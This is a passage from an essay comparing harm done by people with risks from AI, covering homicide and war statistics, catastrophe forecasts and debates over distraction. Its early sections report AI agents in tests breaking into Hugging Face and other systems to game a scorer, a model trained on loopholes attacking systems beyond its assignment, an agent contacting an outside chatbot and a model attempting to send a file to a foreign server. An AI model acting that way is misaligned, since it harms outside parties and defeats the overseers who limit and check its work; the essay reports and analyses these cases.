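The clearest human mistake, apart from the impossible tasks, was poor supervision. OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It had also switched off some safeguards so the tests would measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

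The scoring may have been a mistake as well. Financiarul reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 point and a fail 0, and that a cheat escapes notice with probability *q*. Then

expected score from cheating = *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*.

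An honest admission of failure scores 0, so cheating is the better choice if there is any chance at all of getting away with it. If the scorer instead deducted *k* points from a cheat it caught, the expected score would be *q* − (1 − *q*) × *k*, and cheating would pay only when

*q* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

With a penalty of 4 points, an agent would need more than an 80% chance of escaping notice. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one reason for what happened. It can't be the only one, because a score influences an agent only if earlier training has taught it to pursue scores.

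An Anthropic experiment, also described by Financiarul, suggests how that could happen. The researchers gave a model tasks with known loopholes and repeatedly rewarded it for using them. Afterwards the model was more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers, which is similar to what OpenAI's agents did. It is still unknown whether those agents' training had rewarded similar shortcuts. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to answer this question, among others, after such incidents.

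This attack was a case of human error by the loose standard behind Cerf and Waytz's figure of 95% for security breaches, because people's mistakes made it possible. Some writers would go further and count all such harm as a human failing. But nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, approved the break-in or knew that it was coming. In the espionage campaign, people chose every victim and approved every break-in. The remedies therefore differed. Banning the spies' accounts ended their use of Claude, but OpenAI had no culprit to ban and had to change its tests, monitoring and training.

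Precautions against malicious people also hindered the defence. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told a conference in Helsinki in November 2026 that his team had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, since a request to study an attack can look like a request to carry one out. The team had to switch to an open model that it could adapt, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

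### Other incidents during tests

The Hugging Face attack was one of several reported incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its complaint says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK, which cautions against reading the larger number as a count of successful attacks. The complaint names the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among those affected. It also alleges that agents gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in training allegedly contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected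 this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. No court has yet tested these claims.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Both may be right. A careless company will have more of these incidents and notice them later, but one company's culture can't explain incidents at other companies. According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

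These incidents don't yet give a reliable rate. Reuters found that companies often disclosed them weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had discovered them. In the July tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them (700 ÷ 20,000). But the attackers did not make 700 independent decisions, because they ran on a small number of models and read the same messages. There is also no human baseline. A comparable test would give an exam to a large group of security specialists, some with impossible tasks and all with a way to talk privately, and count how many attacked an outside company to pass. Presumably very few would, partly because they could go to prison.

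### The damage compared with an attack made without AI

Hugging Face's investigators identified about 17,600 actions by the intruders, who were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. According to IBTimes UK, the only customer content the intruders reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests. The company found no effect on other customers' models or data, and Wolf said that no critical information was stolen. The repairs may have cost more than the intrusion itself. Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that about a third of the company's systems had to be rebuilt, but this is unconfirmed.

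Hugging Face recovered quickly, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in November that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). That is his opinion, and his business depends on people sharing AI models freely.

The worst attacks by people have done far more damage than attacks by AI agents that no one ordered. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that copied itself from one computer to the next, against organisations in Ukraine. It soon spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and shut down much of the shipping firm Maersk. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The hackers acted maliciously, but their program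 got out of control without being intelligent, and much of the harm fell on companies they may never have intended to hit.

The comparison is uneven because NotPetya is among the worst of very many attacks over several decades, while agents have been able to mount attacks of their own for only a short time. Even if the two kinds of attack were equally dangerous on average, the worst human attack so far would almost certainly be bigger than the worst by an agent, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village.

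Aims also affect the size of the damage. NotPetya's makers wanted to destroy data, so every computer it reached was a loss. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get information about a scorer, and deleting other people's files would not have helped. This partly protected Hugging Face, but only by luck. An agent without malice has no reason to do damage for its own sake, but it may have no reason to avoid damage either, and how much it does will depend on the obstacles to its goal.

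The damage from the Hugging Face attack is more fully attributable to AI than the damage from the espionage campaign. The Chinese group could have broken into some of the same organisations by hand, so Claude accounts only for the additional intrusions and the time saved. Nobody would have attacked Hugging Face that week to learn how a test was marked if OpenAI's agents had not done so.

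## The yearly toll of violence and the forecasts of catastrophe

No deaths have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face or the Chinese espionage campaign, whereas people kill hundreds of thousands of other people every year. Past deaths don't settle which danger is greater, because the worst things that people or AI might do in the coming years have never happened.

### Deaths from homicide and war

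In 2024 the world's homicide rate was 5.1 per 100,000 people, down from 5.9 in 2015, according to *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, from the UN Statistics Division. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is roughly 420,000 deaths a year. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which collects the data, gave an average of about 440,000 a year for 2019 to 2021 in *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour*.

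UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026) defines intentional homicide as an unlawful killing by someone who meant to cause death or serious injury. The definition is close to malice and includes terrorist attacks and unlawful killings by police. The global figure is partly an estimate, because many countries don't report every year. If a country has reported only one rate since 2000, UNODC uses that rate for all the other years.

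Wars and other organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of its conflict data. At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine. One-sided violence, mostly attacks on civilians, killed another 76,500 people worldwide. That was more than five times as many as in 2024, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

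The UN's human rights office, by contrast, recorded a 23% fall in civilian conflict deaths in 2025, to 37,163. It counts only deaths it has documented, and it couldn't establish whether a further 13,165 victims were civilians. Part of the fall is also an artefact of when deaths were recorded. The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* notes that newly opened Syrian records had raised the 2024 figure, although many of the deaths they added had probably happened earlier.

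Homicide and war together kill about 650,000 people a year. The two counts overlap a little, since a murder by a Mexican drug cartel can appear in both. Not every death in war is due to malice, because a conscript may bear no ill will towards the man he shoots.

### What the incident databases count

Nobody seems to publish a comparable yearly total of deaths linked to AI. The usual sources are incident databases compiled from news reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 346 cases in 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes, according to TechRound (2026). The OECD's monitor lists about 18,857 incidents and hazards, including a near miss between a driverless vehicle and a schoolgirl in Singapore.

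These counts are poor measures of harm. A fatal crash counts the same as a faked photograph, and a recent AI Incident Database (2026) roundup includes disputes about layoffs and rents. According to TIME, the number of reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because of greater media attention. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's editors also revise the totals for past years. The editors have tried to add statements from the companies involved, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few official responses.

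Deaths are hard to attribute to AI even when someone reports them. Tuovinen (2026) examined known incidents in which an AI system was directly or indirectly linked to a death. The link is direct when a driverless car runs over and kills a pedestrian. If a chatbot discusses suicide with a teenager who later kills himself, the link is at most indirect, and a court may have to decide whether he would have died anyway. If an army uses AI to choose a target, the people it kills belong in Uppsala's figures, but they may never appear in a database of AI incidents.

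Such gaps could hide many deaths, but hardly hundreds of thousands a year. Most of the recorded harm also involves people using AI against others. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 57% of the 2025 incidents that had been reported when one count was made.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose that kitchen fires kill two people a year in a town below a dam. The dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting in any year, and a burst would kill 10,000 people. The two dangers can be compared by their expected deaths:

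expected deaths = probability of the event × deaths if it happens.

The dam's expected toll is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year, five times the toll from fires. Yet the chance that it would have held for the past 50 years is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. If it did, the town's records would show 100 deaths from fires and none from the dam, just as they would if the dam were perfectly safe.

The international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, also advises people to weight the impact of a risk by its likelihood, according to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The hard part is finding the likelihood of something that has never happened. One method is the "rule of three". If an event hasn't occurred in *n* years, its yearly probability is probably below

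3 ÷ *n*.

By 2022, the world had gone 77 years since the bombing of Hiroshima without a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity. The rule of three, which divides three by the number of years without an event, puts the upper limit on the risk of such a war at about 4% a year. That still allows a chance of more than one in four over eight years. AI agents have acted on their own for perhaps two years, so the same formula gives 150%, which rules out nothing. The record therefore can't show which danger is greater, and people have to use judgment.

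### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgments in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other global risks, and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics.

The tournament had four stages, in which participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade each other and revised their numbers. Each team also wrote up its main arguments. Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, so for questions about the years after 2030 the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, encourages careful thought, but it could also reward people for knowing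 their colleagues' opinions.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives each group's median forecast at the end. The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute.

| Catastrophe and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
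| Nuclear: 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI: 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI: 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while the experts' figures put AI higher. But the experts' two figures come from different groups. The nuclear specialists may have ranked AI below nuclear war, and the AI specialists may have chosen their field because AI worried them. The nuclear figure doesn't depend only on the 13 nuclear specialists, since 45 experts from other fields also gave 8%.

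In 2022, superforecasters judged a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 to be 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe, and experts judged it about 3 times as likely. These forecasts support Cerf and Waytz's argument about the near term.

However, the rows do not separate harm caused by people from harm caused by machines. The nuclear question included a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm, which would be an error rather than malice. Participants also named nuclear weapons as one way AI might cause a catastrophe, so the same war could belong in either row.

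The teams' arguments show how little evidence they had for their forecasts. On nuclear war, some participants took the past rate of catastrophes as zero, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Participants also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, and therefore about whether even a large war would kill 800 million people.

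On AI, they disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive in time and how such systems could kill so many. Some expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the risk would be obvious, while others expected people to give AI control of them because it would run them much more efficiently.

The ranking of dangers also depends on how severe an event must be to count. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing this by 2100, about five times their figure for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would probably spare some people in remote places, whereas an AI might hunt down survivors, as the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested.

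### From forecasts to expected deaths

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. For the superforecasters' 0.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030,

expected deaths ≥ 0.005 × 800 million = 4 million.

That is at least 500,000 a year over the roughly eight years from the tournament to the end of 2030. Their 0.01% forecast for AI gives 80,000 expected deaths, or 10,000 a year. The table compares these results with the deaths that people already cause.

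| Danger | Deaths or expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Homicide, 2024 | about 420,000 |
| War and other organised violence, 2025 | 244,600 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030, superforecasters | at least 500,000 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030, nuclear experts | at least 1,000,000 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, superforecasters | at least 10,000 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030, AI experts | at least 350,000 |

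Homicide alone kills about 40 times as many people a year as the expected yearly toll of AI catastrophe under the superforecasters' estimates, but the two tolls are nearly equal under the AI experts' estimates. They would match if the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were about 0.42%, since 0.0042 × 800 million deaths ÷ 8 years is 420,000 deaths a year. The comparison therefore depends on whether the true chance is nearer to one in 10,000 or one in 240.

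Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The AI experts' figure also depends on which experts are asked. Among the five who best predicted other people's forecasts, the median for 2030 was 0.03%, which reduces expected deaths from 350,000 a year to 30,000.

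The sum counts every catastrophe as killing exactly 800 million people, the minimum that would qualify. If a typical nuclear catastrophe killed 2 billion, the expected deaths from nuclear catastrophe would be two and a half times as high. The sum also leaves out smaller disasters. Superforecasters thought there was a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, eight times the chance they gave a nuclear catastrophe.

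It also uses a group's median forecast as the probability, although a few very worried forecasters can raise the mean far above the median. If five forecasters say 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%, the median is 0.5% but the mean is about 2.6%. Finally, the sum treats a small chance of a vast number of deaths as equivalent to a steady toll. On these forecasts, by far the most likely death toll from a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 is zero, whereas homicide will certainly kill a few million people.

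The result also depends strongly on the period. Between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' chance of an AI catastrophe rises by 0.72 percentage points and their chance of a nuclear one by 1.33 points. Assuming 800 million deaths per catastrophe, as before, that makes about 290,000 expected deaths a year from AI and 530,000 from nuclear weapons, so the ratio falls from 50 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. On the experts' figures, the expected toll from AI exceeds the nuclear one, at about 1.9 million deaths a year against just under 1 million. Someone who accepts these forecasts can consistently hold that people are the greater danger until 2030 and that AI may be the greater danger soon afterwards.

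### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and both groups had done badly on the ones about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' probabilities with what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
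| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but the two groups were nearly equally accurate over the whole set. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that assumed nothing would change. Short-run accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk, so the results don't show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

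Test scores have since weakened one reason for the low estimates, the suspicion that recent progress in AI was mostly hype. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of his colleagues held this suspicion. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey was more worried about AI than most participants and saw only some of the teams.

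Faster AI progress might not raise the forecasts much. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe by 2030 also rose fourfold, it would be about 0.04%, or 40,000 expected deaths a year, which is still a tenth of the toll from homicide. The comparison is rough because the survey was about extinction by 2100 rather than catastrophe by 2030.

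The institute then brought together a small group of people who disagreed strongly about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger estimates that they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, but they barely changed their forecasts. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The best one would probably narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

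Both sides thought AI would probably exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%, so much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come. The sceptics also said they would raise their estimate for 2100 about tenfold, to 1%, if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They thought there was about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030.

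### What 272 experts expected in late 2025

Saeri and colleagues asked a different group about the years 2025 to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. From September to November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. Slattery and colleagues' catalogue lists 24 types of risk, and each specialist rated only those they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm.

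The results look far more alarming than the tournament's. If organisations took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, whether the harm came from misuse, misalignment or accident. With practical and affordable precautions, that figure fell to 12%, but the experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

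The Delphi study's results differ from the tournament's mostly because the two define "catastrophic" differently. The Delphi study counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy, while the tournament required 800 million deaths. Ten cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya would reach the Delphi study's financial threshold even if they killed no one. Multiplying 21.5% by a million deaths would therefore not give a valid figure for the table above, because an expert may have been thinking of a purely financial catastrophe, such as a banking crisis.

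The 18 risks overlap, since one attack on a power grid could count under several headings, so they do not combine into near-certain disaster. If each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They also acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about those risks.

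The study is more useful for comparing kinds of AI risk with each other, since it uses the same threshold for all of them. The experts gave a 21% chance for weapons and cyberattacks, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, and about 17% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. The uncertainty around the first figure runs from 15% to 27.5%, so the order could easily be reversed. These experts saw the two dangers as about the same size over the next five years.

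### Each side accuses the other of bias

When records and forecasts can't settle a dispute, people tend to attribute their opponents' views to psychology. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* does this, arguing that several well-known errors lead people to neglect the largest dangers. One is the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who remember small floods prepare for small floods, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity seems unreal because nobody remembers one.

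Another is scope neglect, a failure to adjust one's concern to the size of the harm. In an experiment that Yudkowsky described, people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Someone with scope neglect would worry hardly more about a billion deaths than about a thousand.

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, by a psychologist, makes the opposite charge, that fear of AI is the bias. It traces the fear to a time before laws and courts, when strangers were often dangerous. People who took fright at an unfamiliar footprint were more likely to survive, and strangers who seemed more capable were more frightening. This would explain why people imagine aliens and ghosts as hostile without evidence of what either would want. AI is another unfamiliar, capable mind. Like Pinker, the psychologist thinks that an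 intelligent machine need not be aggressive, and adds that people can breed AI to serve them as they bred dogs.

Both accounts are plausible, and both can be true of the same person. The tournament provides weak evidence that scope neglect can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. The institute also surveyed about 480 members of the public. Their median estimate was 7% for the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and 4% for a nuclear catastrophe. Taken literally, these figures imply that more than half of such attacks would lead to at least 800 million deaths, while the superforecasters' figures imply about one in eight. Dividing medians from separate questions gives only a rough ratio, but the public seems to have distinguished much less than the superforecasters between a terrible event and one almost a million times worse.

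Yudkowsky's chapter also gives sceptics an argument against AI fears: the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more likely than a vague one although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations, and gave a higher figure. A vivid account of how an AI escapes, builds a factory and releases a virus may persuade readers for the same reason.

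Neither diagnosis shows how large the danger is. A person who fears AI for a bad evolutionary reason can still be right, and one who ignores it out of scope neglect may be right by luck. Yudkowsky warned his readers about this, and advised anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to refute the opponent's factual claims first. One factual claim in the Quillette article is that drives such as conquest and aggression don't arise by accident. That may well be true, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed neither drive. Another claim, from 2017, is that a real human-like AI was unlikely "in the next few decades". Whether that was wrong depends on what "human-like" means, but the tournament's superforecasters, who also expected slower progress, have already been wrong about the tests they agreed to forecast.

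## Two arguments for putting human failings first

Someone who thinks the forecasts are too uncertain to rank the two dangers may still want less talk of AI catastrophe. One argument is that such talk draws attention away from present dangers. Another is that AI can threaten humanity only through people's failings, so addressing those failings would also address the threat from AI.

### What the warnings might distract from

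Critics who call AI catastrophe a distraction disagree about what it distracts from, but most mean the harm that AI already does. A 2023 Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, complained that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and engineers dominates the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru went further the same year. She regards the warnings as a diversion by people who themselves invest heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists harms such critics have in mind, including wrongful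 arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

Cerf and Waytz are concerned about the wars, leaks and lies that people cause without AI. Gebru would welcome more news about biased algorithms, but it could worsen the problem Cerf and Waytz complain about, because it would be more news about AI.

In Noema magazine in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues feared that making extinction by AI a global priority would draw attention away from AI's effects on workers and privacy, and from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They compared the danger to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend little because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. The comparison holds only if an AI catastrophe is also very unlikely, which is the point in dispute.

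### Attention and worry during the pandemic

Both versions of the argument assume that concern about one danger reduces concern about others. Psychologists call this the "finite pool of worry", a phrase that Elke Weber of Princeton University coined in 2006, according to the Climate Institute. The hypothesis is that this happens because people have limited emotional resources for worry. It drew attention after the 2008 financial crisis as an explanation for why the public lost interest in climate change.

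Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, tested the hypothesis in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023). They treated the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment, a sudden change that researchers did not arrange but can learn from. They also tested a separate hypothesis, that attention is finite even if worry is not. Someone can worry about a threat for years without often reading or talking about it.

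The data came from the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change, but their worry about climate change did not fall. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together. Some people saw the threats as related, but that did not fully explain the pattern. Sisco and colleagues found the same thing in a large sample of Americans followed over time.

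An earlier poster by the team, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports the same result for terrorism. This is the closest evidence for Cerf and Waytz's version of the argument, because terrorists intend harm and rarely need AI to cause it.

British data support the same conclusion. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021) reports a survey of 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. It found little sign that they had become less concerned about climate change, which they considered a bigger threat than COVID-19. According to the British Psychological Society, the same researchers looked at about 124 million UK tweets and found that tweets about climate change had declined.

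Cerf and Waytz cite Sisco and colleagues for the finding about attention but not the one about worry. How much the omission matters depends on whether worry or attention leads to action. A government that is still worried about terrorism may keep paying for airport security whatever is in the news. But a parliament has limited days for debate, and a problem that nobody mentions may not get one of them. The pandemic, which shut schools and killed millions of people, was also a far stronger competitor for attention than AI. News about AI therefore probably draws much less attention away from war or crime, but none of these studies measured how much.

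### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the version that concerns AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants:

- Study 1: 3,000 Americans in February.
- Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May.
- Study 3: 4,800 Americans in June.

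The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all have the same tone. One group of participants read five about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk.

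| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
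| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short of it |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false positives even if none of the effects were real, so they corrected for the number of tests. The fall did not recur in the larger Study 3, where participants also considered AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

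This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers dismiss AI's present harms. However, the questionnaire listed those harms, which directed everyone's attention to them. The ratings are therefore closer to what Sisco and colleagues called worry, which also persisted during the pandemic. The experiments can't show what participants would have read or talked about without being prompted, so the results are still consistent with attention being finite.

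They also do not test Cerf and Waytz's version. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other social issues in one of the earlier studies, but their article reports no result for that question.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If warnings of extinction have little effect on the public, they can't be much of a distraction.

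### Newspapers, laws and money

The Nature editors worried mainly about governments and companies, and a survey of individuals can't show how those institutions act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's results, which leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding or regulation.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out what would have to happen for present harms to lose. In simple terms,

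change in attention to present harms = change in total attention to AI − change in attention to catastrophe.

Suppose that a newspaper prints ten articles a month about AI, six on present harms and four on catastrophe. It then increases the number on catastrophe to nine. If the total stays at ten, it prints only one article on present harms. If public interest raises the total to 17, it prints eight on present harms, two more than before.

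The limited evidence suggests that the total grew. Häggström describes a study by Grunewald, which found that attention and resources for work on AI's present harms rose substantially in the rest of 2023 after that year's two open statements. The spread of ChatGPT and its successors over the same period could alone have caused the increase. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about the dangers of advanced AI gave more support to dealing with its present problems. Häggström, who says his own sympathies are mostly with research on catastrophe, calls both studies preliminary.

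Both sides cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) present it as an example of fear of catastrophe shaping policy, and report critics' complaint that such bills steer debate away from present problems. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content. The veto is evidence about which laws California got, but not much evidence about how much time legislators and their staff spent on the bill, which is closer to what the critics mean by distraction.

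Sometimes the two concerns conflict. Richards and colleagues note that limits on publishing AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable system but could also make companies less open and protect monopolies. More attention to both problems would not remove that conflict. In other cases, work on one helps with the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now can make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, fake recordings of a president could mislead a rival government during a nuclear crisis.

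Attention to AI disaster might be justified even if it does distract from other problems. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) criticised the Nature editors for ignoring a basic rule of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Richards and colleagues had already objected that, by this kind of reasoning, even the smallest chance of an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else. Price replied that experts put the chance of an AI disaster much higher than that.

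His rule supports paying some attention to AI catastrophe, but it also applies to nuclear war. In 2022, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was 50 times as likely as an AI one, so anyone who relies on their figures should give nuclear war at least as much attention over that period. The rule therefore partly supports Cerf and Waytz, but it doesn't justify ignoring AI catastrophe.

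### The argument from human frailty

Swoboda and colleagues assembled the second argument from interviews and press articles, and they don't claim that any one person holds all of it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so the group is not neutral about the conclusion. They use "human frailty" to mean people's ordinary limits, which can be physical, such as slow reactions, mental, such as ignorance and bias, or moral, such as selfishness and recklessness. A whole organisation can also have such limits. Frailty may affect how people design, use and regulate AI. A designer may choose training data carelessly, a user may trust the system too much, and a regulator may favour a company she hopes to work for.

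In plain words, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI can endanger humanity only through human failings.
2. Reducing those failings therefore reduces the danger.
3. People have other good reasons to reduce them.
4. The danger of AI taking over therefore needs little work of its own.

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is quite likely could accept all of this, so the argument is more generous than the one about distraction. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with familiar human weaknesses. The mistakes that led to the attack on Hugging Face are an example of these weaknesses.

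But even if every AI catastrophe needed a human failing, that failing might not be the easiest thing to change. A house fire needs oxygen, yet people protect their houses with smoke alarms and sound wiring rather than by removing the oxygen.

### Harm with nobody at fault

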